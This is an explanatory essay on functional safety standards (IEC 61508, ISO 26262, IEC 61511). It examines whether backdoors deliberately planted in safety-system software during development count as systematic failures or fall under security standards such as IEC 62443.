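# Do Deliberately Inserted Faults Count as Systematic Failures Under Functional Safety Standards?

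## Random failures, systematic failures and planted faults

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant and an automatic train stop as typical safety systems. Unlike a handrail, these protect people only if their sensors, processors and software work correctly.

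Engineers build such systems to published standards. The most general is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It began in the process industries, and other sectors have since adapted it. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard on functional safety. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, but it has not yet been published. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which covers only electrical and electronic systems in series production road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018).

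Both standards divide failures into random hardware failures, which come from physical decay, and systematic failures, which come from errors in a product's design, manufacture, documentation or operation. Sabotage during development fits this division awkwardly. If someone deliberately writes a dangerous defect into a shutdown system, the defect looks like an ordinary design fault but has a malicious cause. A planted fault, meaning one put into a product on purpose before it enters service, could belong with the systematic failures, with the attacks that security standards cover, or with neither.

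### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes them as a chain. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state in some part of the system. A failure occurs when an error causes the system to stop delivering the service it should deliver.

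Suppose a controller must close a valve when the pressure in a tank passes 10 bar. Years of heating and cooling have cracked a solder joint on the pressure sensor's circuit board. The crack is the fault. Vibration then opens the joint and the controller reads zero, which is the error. If the pressure rises past 10 bar and the valve stays open, the system has failed. The failure of a small part is also a fault in the larger system that contains it.

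A fault does not always cause a failure. It may lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never affect the system's output because the system overwrites the wrong value before using it or a redundant part supplies the right one. A fault can also exist without an earlier failure having caused it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the first edition's definitions, gives the example of a design fault, which is present from the start in a product where nothing has broken.

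### Why engineers treat the two kinds of failure differently

The cracked joint leads to a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular joint will fail, but across many joints the rate is steady enough to measure. The usual unit is the FIT, which *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a safety glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines as one failure per billion hours of operation. A sensor rated at 100 FIT would run for more than a thousand years on average before failing. That average is little help in predicting when a single sensor will fail, but an operator of 10,000 such sensors can expect about nine failures a year and stock spares accordingly.

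A controller with perfect hardware can still have a systematic failure. Suppose its programmer wants the valve to close at 10 bar, but looks up the figure in pounds per square inch and enters 145 in a field that the software reads in bar. The valve will now stay open at any pressure the tank can survive. Every copy of the controller has the same fault, so replacing the unit doesn't fix it. The cause remains until someone changes the software or the procedure that let the number through. The failure will occur every time someone raises the pressure to 11 bar on a test bench, but it doesn't result from wear, so there is no rate to measure. The IEC draft gives this as a major difference between the two kinds of failure, since engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy but can't do so for systematic failures.

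Redundancy is the usual answer to random failure. Engineers build two channels, each with its own sensor and processor, and let either of them close the valve. If each channel fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it, and the failures are independent, both fail together on 1 in 10,000:

P(both fail) = 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Shared heat or a shared power supply can make hardware channels fail together, and engineers make an allowance for such common causes. A shared design fault invalidates the multiplication completely. Suppose both channels run the same program, which contains a fault that produces a wrong answer on 1 in 1,000 occasions. On those occasions both channels compute the same wrong answer, so the second gives no protection. The pair now fails about once in 900 occasions, roughly eleven times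 as often as calculated. A third or fourth identical channel would hardly improve the figure.

Avižienis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Identical channels suit physical faults, while a design fault that reliably appears under the same input calls for design diversity, meaning that a separate team designs and writes each channel. They add that a retry can also overcome some design faults, because these depend on a rare combination of timing and internal state that may not recur.

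Diversity is expensive, and most of the effort against systematic failures goes into disciplined development. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), a training talk by the consultancy Silmetric, lists correct and complete specification, software design, testing, analysis, review, user documentation, integration and validation, and care in commissioning, operation, maintenance and modification. In the wrong-unit example, a reviewer who compares the code with the specification should notice the 145, and a tester who raises the pressure past 10 bar certainly will.

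### SIL, systematic capability and ASIL

In IEC 61508, the target for all this work is the safety integrity level (SIL), a four-step scale for how dependable a safety function must be. Fowler reproduces the table of figures behind it, in which one column applies to functions that the plant needs often or all the time and the other to functions that it needs rarely, such as an emergency shutdown.

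| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Engineers set the required level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the tolerable risk. Suppose the pressure in the tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, every unchecked rise would burst the tank, and the tolerable rate is one burst in 50,000 years. The shutdown may then fail on at most 1 in 5,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 band. The two independent channels meet this limit, failing on 1 in 10,000 demands. With the shared software fault, they fail on about 1 in 900, which is in the SIL 2 band.

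A SIL applies to a safety function, such as "close the valve above 10 bar", not to a piece of equipment. Fowler quotes the standard's note that a "SIL 3 controller" is a controller that can support functions up to SIL 3.

IEC 61508 has a separate rating for the equipment itself, systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and rates how well a component's development guards against systematic faults. *Back to Basics 14 Systematic Capability*, published by exida, a company that certifies such equipment, explains that an assessor looks for a design process with procedures that keep errors out. The assessor also looks for mechanisms in the product that catch errors which got in anyway, such as a diagnostic that detects when software runs incorrectly. The SIL is thus what the function needs, and the systematic capability is what the component's makers achieved. People have confused the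 two often enough that the changes listed for the third edition include a clearer separation.

ISO 26262 uses the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to set how strictly engineers must develop a vehicle function, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard covers both random and systematic failures. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains that the risk from both grows as cars use more software and more complex electronics.

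### Safety standards and security standards

A safety engineer starts with a hazard and risk analysis to identify what could cause harm and determine how much risk reduction the plant or vehicle needs. The tank calculation is a small part of such an analysis. A security engineer starts with a threat analysis to identify who could attack, how, and with what effect.

The second kind of work has its own standards. IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems and grades them by security level, meaning the strength of attacker a system should withstand. ISO/SAE 21434 covers road vehicles. A chemical plant may therefore follow IEC 61508 for its shutdown system and IEC 62443 for the network that system runs on, with different specialists in charge of each. The third edition of IEC 61508 mostly keeps this split and refers readers to IEC 62443 for security requirements.

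### A shutdown function with a planted fault

In the tank example, a shutdown function closes a valve when the pressure is too high. It has two redundant channels, either of which can close the valve. Both run the same software and receive data from the same plant network. A developer at the supplier adds a few lines that make the software ignore high pressure after a certain 32-bit value arrives on the network.

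The system works correctly until the value arrives. The added lines are a dormant fault, and the value is the trigger, the input that makes the fault act. A fault that waits for a trigger in this way is a backdoor. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, and only one of them has any effect here. When that value arrives, both channels store the instruction to ignore the sensor. This is an error in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues, but it has no visible effect while the pressure is normal. The failure comes when the pressure rises, perhaps months later, and neither channel closes the valve. Redundancy would have covered a cracked solder joint, but it doesn't help here because, as with the wrong unit, both channels carry the same fault and receive the same input.

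Now suppose the developer meant no harm. While calibrating sensors on a test bench, the developer grew tired of the valve slamming shut and added a command to suppress the high-pressure check. The command was a 32-bit value, chosen so that nobody would send it by accident. The developer should have removed it before release but forgot. The code can be identical to the saboteur's, and the plant can behave the same way if that value ever appears on the network, whether from a corrupted message or from another device that happens to use the same number.

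The two cases differ in what the developer was trying to do, and the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues covers that difference. It classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including when the fault arose, whether it is inside or outside the system, whether it is in hardware or software, and whether whoever caused it had a malicious objective. Both versions of the tank fault are internal, human-made software faults from the development phase, and at first they differ only in objective. The forgotten command is then classed as a mistake, while the saboteur's lines are classed as malicious logic, a category that includes Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors.

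The taxonomy has another category between the two. A developer may knowingly leave the command in because service technicians find it handy, without thinking through what happens if it arrives during operation. Avižienis and colleagues call this a deliberate but nonmalicious fault, the product of a bad decision. An investigator who finds the code after an accident may struggle to tell which of the three kinds of fault it is.

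### Planted during development, or broken into in service

A malicious act against the shutdown function is not a planted fault if it comes from outside while the system is in use. For example, an intruder might enter the plant's network and raise the pressure limit from 10 bar to 145. The result for the tank would be the same as with the programmer's wrong unit, but the supplier would have delivered the product with the correct limit. Such intrusions usually need a vulnerability, an existing weakness that lets the outside act do damage, such as a missing password check on the command that changes the limit. That weakness is often itself an unintentional design fault.

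A planted fault is already present when the customer accepts the system. The attacker need not do anything further, because the trigger could be a date or a message that the plant sends during normal operation.

Whether a malicious act counts as planting a fault depends on when in the product's life it happens, not on who does it. An insider, someone with authorised access who acts against the product's purpose, can plant a fault as a developer, or can exceed the rights of the job as an operator and tamper with a running system. An outsider who breaks into the supplier's computers and alters the code before release has also planted a fault, even though the attack began as an intrusion into a different system. Software updates make the distinction less clear because they change a system already in use. Avižienis and colleagues treat every such modification as a form of development, and on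 that reading a malicious change in a later update is also a planted fault.

### What depends on the classification

The classification affects the supplier's work plan. If the saboteur's lines count as a potential systematic failure, the safety team is responsible for preventing them, using the reviews and tests required for the SIL. Those tests mostly compare the product with its specification, for example by raising the pressure to see whether the valve closes. If the lines count as an attack, they belong in the threat analysis, provided it lists the supplier's own developers as possible attackers. That analysis leads to different checks, such as finding out who can change the code without a second person's approval and whether the program responds to undocumented messages.

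The assessor may also change. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft that national committees voted on before the final text, contains a binding annex on how independent people must be to verify, validate, audit or assess a safety system. Those people judge functional safety, whereas a security assessor applies other criteria, may work for another company, and may never see the argument for why the tank is safe.

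That argument is the safety case, which the draft describes as a clear and defensible justification, backed by evidence, that the product meets every relevant requirement. Whether planted faults count as systematic failures affects what the failure figure in the safety case covers. According to the IEC draft, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but a supplier who has met all the requirements may still claim the target figure for the safety function as a whole. For the tank, at SIL 3, that is a failure on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If planted faults are systematic failures, the claim also covers sabotage, even though the function will fail on every demand after the trigger arrives. If they are not, the figure holds only if everyone who handled the software was honest, and the supplier must either state that assumption in the safety case or support it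 with evidence from security work.

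## The view that a planted fault is a systematic fault

IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure by how it relates to its cause and what it takes to remove that cause. The definition does not mention intent. A supplier who applies it literally to the sabotaged shutdown function will probably conclude that the saboteur's code is another source of systematic failure, and that the safety team must deal with it.

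### The IEC definition applied to the shutdown function

*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the 2010 definition of systematic failure in full. A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operational procedures, the documentation or "other relevant factors" can eliminate that cause. The 1997 draft uses the same wording.

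To count as a systematic failure, the sabotage must first cause the shutdown function to fail. The 1997 IEC draft defines a failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. Once both channels have stored the saboteur's instruction, the valve will stay open even if the pressure passes 10 bar. Closing the valve was the required function, so this is a failure whatever the reason for it. A note in the draft adds that engineers may specify some functions as behaviour to avoid, and that the behaviour is a failure if it occurs. The note would cover a saboteur who adds a harmful action, such as making the valve reopen after technicians have shut it for repairs.

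The failure is linked deterministically to its cause, because once the 32-bit value has arrived, the valve stays open every time the pressure rises, in every copy of the product. It is less obvious which cause the definition refers to, because the failure depends on the added lines, the trigger and the developer's decision to write the lines. The definition also requires that a modification can eliminate the cause, which narrows the choice. The added lines clearly meet this requirement. No modification can undo the developer's past decision, although a change of procedure could stop the next developer from releasing code alone.

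As with the wrong unit, replacing the controller doesn't help. This matches the definition's first note, that corrective maintenance without modification will usually leave the cause in place. Morgan (2018), replying to Ladkin under the same title, questions part of the definition, asking how anyone could eliminate a failure by documenting it. The mention of documentation makes more sense if the document itself is at fault, such as a manual that tells technicians to suppress the pressure check at the wrong moment. On that reading, the definition lists the places where a wrong instruction can occur, and program code is an obvious one.

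According to the second note, someone can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause. An engineer who knows the saboteur's value can repeatedly send it on a test bench, raise the pressure to 11 bar and watch the valve stay open. A backdoor fits this note better than many accidental faults do, because the saboteur can't use a trigger that isn't reproducible. By contrast, Avižienis and colleagues observe that most development faults remaining in large software are hard to reproduce.

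An engineer who doesn't know the value would find the failure harder to reproduce. Sending all 4.3 billion values at 1,000 per second takes about 50 days, and the engineer must first suspect that such a value exists. But the note concerns whether a known cause will reproduce the failure, not how easy that cause is to find.

IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines *systematic failure* differently. Its 2015 entry requires that the failure consistently occur under particular conditions of handling, storage or use, and that its cause originate in specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. The backdoor meets both this definition and the one in IEC 61508. Ladkin, who once worked with the committee responsible for that part of the vocabulary, says the definitions differ because that committee shares almost no members with the one behind IEC 61508.

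### Only two categories of failure

According to the fourth note, the standard categorises failures in a safety-related system as random hardware failures or systematic failures. Ladkin takes this to mean that every failure of such a system is systematic unless it is a random hardware failure ("your kit breaks", in Ladkin's words). If that is right, the shutdown system's failure is systematic, because no part of the system has decayed and so the failure isn't a random hardware failure. This argument doesn't depend on the exact meaning of "deterministic".

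The origin of the two categories gives this view some support. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* reports that standards committees created them while discussing which failures to include in the probability calculation. They decided to include random failures and exclude systematic ones. A division made for that purpose has to cover every failure, because each one is either included or not. Engineers have no failure rate for sabotage, so it would go with the systematic failures.

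The same history makes the label less informative. If "systematic" covers whatever the calculation leaves out, the faults it covers may have little else in common. A planted fault could then count as systematic even if nobody designed the standard's reviews and tests to stop it.

Engineers also dispute the boundary between the categories. Morgan gives the example of stray photons that change a bit in memory. This event is physically random but hardly a case of degradation, so if there are only two categories, the resulting failure must be systematic, which is odd for something that looks so much like chance. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* suggests that some early chip failures are arguably systematic, because the factory should have traced and removed their causes. Neither dispute much weakens the argument about planted faults, because both concern hardware and neither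 produces a third category that could include sabotaged software.

A more serious problem is that the argument covers too much. When an intruder raises the pressure limit in a running plant, no hardware has decayed either, so by the same reasoning the resulting failure is also systematic. Someone who holds the view can accept this, since the remedy is a modification, such as adding the missing password check, and the definition lists operational procedures as well as design. But the safety team would then be responsible for every successful attack on the shutdown function, although IEC refers readers to IEC 62443 for security requirements. The fourth note is therefore strong evidence that planted faults are systematic only for readers who also call intrusions systematic failures.

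### A planted fault that acts at random

A saboteur doesn't have to use a trigger. The added lines could draw a random number each time the pressure passes 10 bar and leave the valve open on 1 occasion in 50, a method that saboteurs have used in real software packages. The sabotaged channel would then behave much like an unreliable piece of hardware. If each channel draws its own number, redundancy even works:

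P(both fail) = 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500

That is in the SIL 3 band. If both channels generate the same sequence of numbers, they fail together on 1 demand in 50, which is in the SIL 1 band.

Under IEC 61508, a failure caused by a deliberately random program can't be a random hardware failure, because that category requires a degradation mechanism in the hardware. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling contractors' lexicon, gives a wider definition that covers any failure that occurs randomly, including failures that depend on demand. Its examples are hardware decay and human lapses from stress or tiredness, so a deliberately random program would be an unusual case even under that definition.

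Whether the failure is systematic depends on how strictly one reads "deterministic". Most programs get their random numbers from a calculation that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number. An engineer who knows the starting number can reproduce every failure, so the failures meet the definition. A saboteur could instead take the numbers from electrical noise in a circuit. Nobody could then reproduce a particular failure, although deleting the planted lines would still stop them all.

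The essay *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* equates "deterministic" with "non-random" and prefers the IEC 61508 definition because it is so restrictive. It criticises IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, for classing many non-deterministic failures as systematic. On this strict reading, the noise-driven fault is neither random nor systematic, which contradicts the fourth note. On a looser reading, "deterministic" means only that the failures have a definite cause and that removing that cause ends them. Every failure is then either random or systematic, and the systematic category includes accidental software faults that depend on unrepeatable timing, which the strict reading might exclude.

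In this example, anyone who finds the lines can state the failure rate exactly, but nobody could have calculated beforehand the chance that a developer would write them. The random-acting fault is typical of systematic faults in this respect. According to the 2010 text, systematic failures are difficult to quantify because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

### Whether sabotage is a human error

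The main textual objection comes from the definition's third note. Its examples of causes of systematic failures include human error in the safety requirements specification, in the design, manufacture, installation and operation of hardware, and in the design and implementation of software. In the 1997 draft, IEC defines human error, or "mistake", as an action or inaction "that produces an unintended result". Sabotage that keeps a valve open as planned does not fit this definition, because the saboteur intended the result.

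Safety practice often makes the same distinction. The British safety regulator HSE divides human failure into errors, which are unintended actions or decisions, and violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. An opponent of the view can argue that the examples show the committee was thinking of people who make mistakes, and that the definition's general wording shouldn't extend to people who do harm on purpose.

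The usual reply is that examples don't limit a definition. The note says that causes "include" human error, and the definition itself doesn't require human error. This reply is sound, but dismissing the third note merely for being a note would be inconsistent, because the claim that there are only two categories also comes from a note.

Another reply is that sabotage in a finished product normally involves somebody's mistake. A reviewer may have missed the lines, or a manager may have let one developer change and release code alone. The 1997 definition includes inaction, and neither the reviewer nor the manager intended the result, so even a reader who insists on human error can find one among the causes of the failure. But many intrusions also involve a mistake, such as forgetting the password check, so this reply also makes it hard to keep attacks on running systems out of the category.

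The third edition may weaken the objection. In the 2025 draft, IEC defines human error as a discrepancy between the action someone took or omitted and the one "intended or required". The result no longer has to be unintended. The saboteur did what they intended, but the job required code that closes the valve above 10 bar, and the added lines depart from that. If either discrepancy is enough, sabotage is a human error under this definition.

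The committee probably did not have saboteurs in mind. Electropedia's 2015 entry for *human error* already had almost the same definition, and its examples are performing an incorrect action, omitting a required one, miscalculating and misreading a value. The simplest explanation for the change is that the committee matched its wording to Electropedia's. The draft also places the term directly after "human factors", which concerns usability and how people interact with products.

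Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter either. Hansen (2007), in *Human Error: A Concept Analysis*, notes that people use "human error" for deliberate violations, among other things, and that researchers rarely agree on a definition. The 2025 draft is also subject to change. At most, it removes the phrase the objection mainly relied on. It doesn't show that IEC has decided to treat sabotage as a human error.

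### Design intent in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 defines systematic faults as well as systematic failures. According to *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, a guide from the engineering company eInfochips, a systematic fault is one that produces failures deterministically and that only process or design measures can prevent. Suppose a developer at a brake supplier makes the controller ignore the pedal after a certain message arrives. Every car with that software will lose its brakes in the same way. The supplier could have prevented this by requiring a second person to approve each change, which is a process measure. The planted fault fits this definition about as well as it fits IEC's.

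ISO 26262's statement of scope also limits the standard to hazards caused by the "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide for users of the company's safety analysis software, explains this as a failure, or as unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent". The developer of the brake software deliberately designed it to ignore the pedal. If the developer's intention is the design intent, the brakes are working as designed and there is no malfunction.

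That reading would also exclude honest mistakes. The programmer who entered 145 in a field measured in bar meant to enter 145, and the software does what the programmer wrote, but nobody would conclude that the shutdown function is free of malfunctions. The design intent must therefore be what the organisation set out to build, as recorded in its requirements, and a developer who secretly departs from those requirements doesn't change that intent.

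A saboteur could tamper with the requirements. Suppose a systems engineer at the brake supplier adds a "diagnostic mode" in which the controller ignores the pedal, and the reviewers approve it. The software now matches the recorded intent. But malfunctioning behaviour also includes failures, and in Ansys's guide an element fails when it can no longer perform a function "as required". A note there distinguishes this from performing a function as specified, so an incorrect specification can itself lead to a failure. The specification here is incorrect because drivers require brakes that respond to the pedal.

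A companion standard, ISO 21448, makes this last case less certain. Its introduction lists hazards due to failures separately from hazards due to insufficiencies of specification (ISO, 2022). A sabotaged specification might belong with the insufficiencies, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope (ISO, 2022). This uncertainty doesn't affect the more common example, in which the requirements are sound and a developer has tampered with the code.

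The automotive wording supports the view without making every intrusion a systematic fault. Ansys's guide describes a systematic failure as one caused during development, manufacturing or maintenance. By that description the brake backdoor is a systematic fault, but a hacker's attack on a moving car need not be. However, the guide is a software company's summary, and a distinction this fine needs to be checked against the standard's own text. The argument from two categories is also weaker for cars, because ISO's introduction places systematic failures and random hardware failures within functional safety but doesn't state that every failure is one or the other.

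### Two taxonomies that include malicious faults

Researchers classified planted faults with other development faults well before the 2010 edition. Avižienis and colleagues trace their taxonomy to 1980 and report that a 1992 version added intentional malicious faults, because the dependability community had realised that nonmalicious faults were only part of the problem. They sort the 31 kinds of fault they consider likely into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults and interaction faults. Malicious logic that a developer writes into a product belongs to the development group, as do honest programming mistakes.

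Their description of the development environment also supports this view. The environment includes tools, test facilities and human developers, some of whom may lack competence or have malicious objectives, so a saboteur on the staff is one of the ordinary sources of development faults.

Security researchers had classified faults in a similar way ten years earlier. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) uses "flaw" to mean a fault in a program, explicitly including faults inserted on purpose. It classifies each flaw by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it is. In one example, a cash machine's programmer adds a condition so that the PIN 9999 works with any card. The saboteur's lines in the shutdown function have the same structure, with a 32-bit value in place of the PIN.

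Landwehr and colleagues applied the scheme to 50 documented flaws, of which 38 entered during development, 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation. Ten of the 50 were malicious. Nine of these, mostly viruses and other Trojan horses, entered during operation. The tenth, Ken Thompson's compiler, dated from development and could insert a backdoor into the password check of later versions of Unix. Landwehr and colleagues caution that their sample isn't representative, so it can't be used to estimate how common planted faults are. But Thompson's compiler shows that whether a flaw is malicious is a separate question from when it entered, since a malicious flaw can date from development.

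*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports Howard's objection that Landwehr and colleagues were wrong to include viruses and Trojan horses as flaws. If a system contains a virus, Howard argues, the flaw is the defect that let the virus in. This argument is persuasive for a virus that reaches a finished system from outside, but less so for the shutdown function, because the saboteur's lines were part of the product the supplier delivered. Even if the real flaw was the supplier's review procedure, that procedure is also among the things that can be modified under IEC's definition.

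The taxonomies show that specialists in both dependability and security have classed planted faults as development faults, and that doing so makes sense. But they can't show what IEC or ISO meant by "systematic". Neither taxonomy has a category with that name, and Avižienis and colleagues leave aside the implementation issues that safety and security standards cover. They also note that their definition of dependability differs from those in existing standards.

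A taxonomy also reflects its purpose. Landwehr and colleagues write that any taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it classifies. They recorded whether a flaw was deliberate because they expected the remedies to differ. If most flaws are accidental, more code review and testing may work, but if most are malicious, hiring more trustworthy programmers and doing more penetration testing may work better. Someone who thinks planted faults need separate treatment could therefore cite the same taxonomy.

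Both taxonomies were available when the IEC prepared the 2010 edition, which kept the 1997 definition and still gave only human error as an example of a cause. The committee would have had no reason to change the definition if it believed either that the definition already covered malice or that malice belonged in another standard.

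## The view that malicious causes belong to security standards

IEC 61508's scope clause, which sets out what its requirements cover, leaves nearly all security work to other documents. Related standards for process plants, machines and cars make similar divisions. Someone can cite these clauses to argue that security standards should cover deliberately inserted faults, even while accepting that such faults fit the definition of a systematic failure. On this view, the IEC committee wrote its requirements to stop engineers making mistakes, and people who intend harm are a problem for IEC 62443 and the specialists who work to it.

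### "Shall" and "should" in the 2010 edition

The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* lists the only four clauses of IEC 61508 that mention security. Clause 1.2 excludes from the standard any requirements for security policies or for the security services needed to meet them. A rule against developers releasing code alone, if it is meant to stop sabotage, is a security policy in this sense, and the access controls that enforce it are a security service.

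The other three clauses are requirements or recommendations. IEC standards mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", and a supplier has to meet only the requirements to conform.

| What engineers do | Clause | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the hazards, including those from "malevolent or unauthorised action" | Part 1, 7.4.2.3 | shall |
| Analyse security threats, if such action is reasonably foreseeable | Part 1, 7.4.2.3 | should |
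| Analyse vulnerabilities and specify security requirements, if there are threats | Part 1, 7.5.2.2 | should |
| Describe in the software's safety manual any security measures taken | Part 3, Annex D | shall |

If the engineers at the chemical plant record that someone might deliberately overfill the tank, they have met the first requirement. The standard then recommends a threat analysis and a vulnerability analysis, and notes to both clauses refer them to IEC 62443 for guidance, but they can skip both analyses and still conform. The last requirement adds little, because a supplier who took no security measures has none to describe. The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve security.

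This pattern fits the view well. Identifying that malice could cause harm is a safety task, and almost everything after that is optional and left to security specialists. Clause 7.4.2.3 also lists malevolent action alongside "fault conditions", which suggests that the two are different. This wording supports the view less than it seems to, because a malevolent action can create a fault condition. The developer's decision to write the backdoor was a malevolent action, and the resulting code is a fault condition.

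The clause is also limited to the hazards of the equipment under control, meaning the tank, and of its ordinary control system. Engineers analyze these hazards before anyone has written the shutdown software. Read literally, the clause requires them to ask how a malicious person could make the pressure rise, but not how a developer could later disable the function that responds to it. The vulnerability analysis could cover that question, if the engineers carry one out.

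### The third edition

The third edition makes the division explicit. The scope of Part 1 states that the series has no normative (binding) requirements for "malevolent action arising from a security risk", except in the hazard and risk analysis phase (IEC, 2026). The scope of Part 2, which covers the design of systems and their hardware, has nearly the same sentence (IEC, 2026). Both refer readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for security, and to a technical report, IEC TR 63069, for coordinating safety and security work.

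This choice was deliberate, and some of the people involved opposed it. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a post to the safety engineers' mailing list about an earlier draft, warns that many readers will be unhappy because cybersecurity is "essentially completely left out". The writer had worked on the revision but did less from December 2019 in protest at how the committee handled cybersecurity.

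The 2025 IEC draft had the same exclusion but added a sentence saying that if a cybersecurity assessment had found a reasonably foreseeable risk, it was "essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases of the system and software lifecycles so that functional safety was still achieved. Those phases include writing the software, so the supplier of the shutdown function would have had some reason to protect its code from its own developers as part of the safety work. The 2026 scope omits the added sentence.

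Two smaller changes go in the same direction. The draft's exclusion referred to a "cybersecurity risk", while the 2026 text refers to a "security risk", which more clearly covers a bribed employee using a legitimate password. The draft's exclusion also applied only to "this document", meaning Part 1, while the new one applies to the whole series, including the software requirements in Part 3.

The deletion may mean little. The deleted sentence used "essential" rather than "shall" or "should", so an assessor could not have been sure what to demand. ISO and IEC's shared drafting rules also keep requirements out of scope clauses, and an editor may have removed the sentence for that reason alone. The scope that IEC has released is an abstract, and the full standard may cover protective measures elsewhere.

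Other parts of the draft scope affect planted faults differently. One item requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of the safety lifecycle. This would close the gap in the 2010 wording, because engineers would have to consider sabotage during software development as well as interference with the tank. Another item excludes the precautions needed to stop "unauthorized persons" from harming the safety system. That phrase describes an intruder better than an insider, since the developer at the supplier is an authorised person who does something unauthorised. A third item repeats the 2010 exclusion of security policies, which covers both intruders and insiders.

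None of this is binding yet, because the third edition has not been published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group whose members help revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date. Until then, suppliers work to the 2010 edition.

### A mandatory security assessment in process plants

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, goes further than IEC 61508. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, the industry's name for a system such as the tank's shutdown. That edition is still current. IEC (2026) included it, with a 2017 amendment, in the set of IEC 61511 documents it put on sale in February.

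The clause closely fits the backdoor. As *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes it, the assessment must describe the threats to the system, including intentional attacks on its hardware, application programs and related software. It must estimate their consequences and likelihood and determine whether the plant needs further risk reduction. It must also consider several phases of the system's life, including design and implementation. Another clause requires the design to be resilient against the risks identified.

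IEC 61511 is a safety standard, but it includes binding requirements about malice. It requires a separate security assessment rather than extending the measures against systematic failure, and its notes refer to security documents, including IEC 62443, for how to do one. These requirements seem to count against the view, but a supporter can reply that IEC 61511 requires the security work and leaves the method to the security standards.

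The list of threats also includes "unintended events resulting from human error", which is harder to explain. If a technician accidentally loads the wrong program into the shutdown system, that event belongs in the security assessment too. The clause thus seems to group events by whether they exploit a security vulnerability, whatever the motive. If so, the process industry's standard supports a separate security assessment but gives little support to the idea that malice separates safety from security.

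According to a note to the clause, the plant owner typically has the information needed for the assessment, so the obligation to do it can fall on the owner and not on the supplier. That makes sense for firewalls and passwords but less sense for a backdoor, because the owner usually can't see who at the supplier was able to change the code.

IEC 62061, the functional safety standard for machinery, refers readers in its scope to a separate technical report, IEC TR 63074, for security measures.

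### Attacks and faults in road vehicles

When ISO revised ISO 26262 in 2018, the security standard for cars did not yet exist. ISO (2018) lists "references to cyber-security" among the main changes. One of these references, clause 5.4.2.3 of Part 2, requires companies to set up communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity. Another, Annex E, gives informative (non-mandatory) guidance on how the two may interact.

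JSA's *ISO 26262 第 2 版 解説書*, a commentary from the Japanese Standards Association, explains that attacks can endanger a vehicle, so meeting ISO 26262 is not enough to make it safe. Other engineers were still writing ISO/SAE 21434, and the committee could not define how the two standards would relate, so it settled for requiring the safety and security sides to cooperate. The commentary adds that safety goals are useful in a threat analysis. At the brake supplier, for example, the safety team could tell the security team that a car must never ignore its brake pedal, and the security team could then ask who might be able to cause that failure.

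The clause supports the view only modestly. It assumes that security is a separate discipline with its own staff, but the committee chose this arrangement partly because the other standard was unfinished. And although the clause requires the two teams to communicate, it doesn't require either to look for planted faults.

ISO 21448, the companion standard on hazards that arise without a fault, seems to settle the matter with a table that assigns each cause of a hazardous event to a standard. Faults in electrical and electronic systems go to ISO 26262, and an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" goes to ISO/SAE 21434.

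However, the table first sorts causes by origin. System faults are under "System", and attacks are under "External factor", together with driver misuse and weather. A developer's backdoor in the brake software is inside the system, so it fits the ISO 26262 row at least as well. If a radio message triggers it, the event arguably fits both rows. If a date triggers it, nothing outside the car has attacked it. The table was probably written with hackers in mind, when there was no reason to provide for a supplier's own staff.

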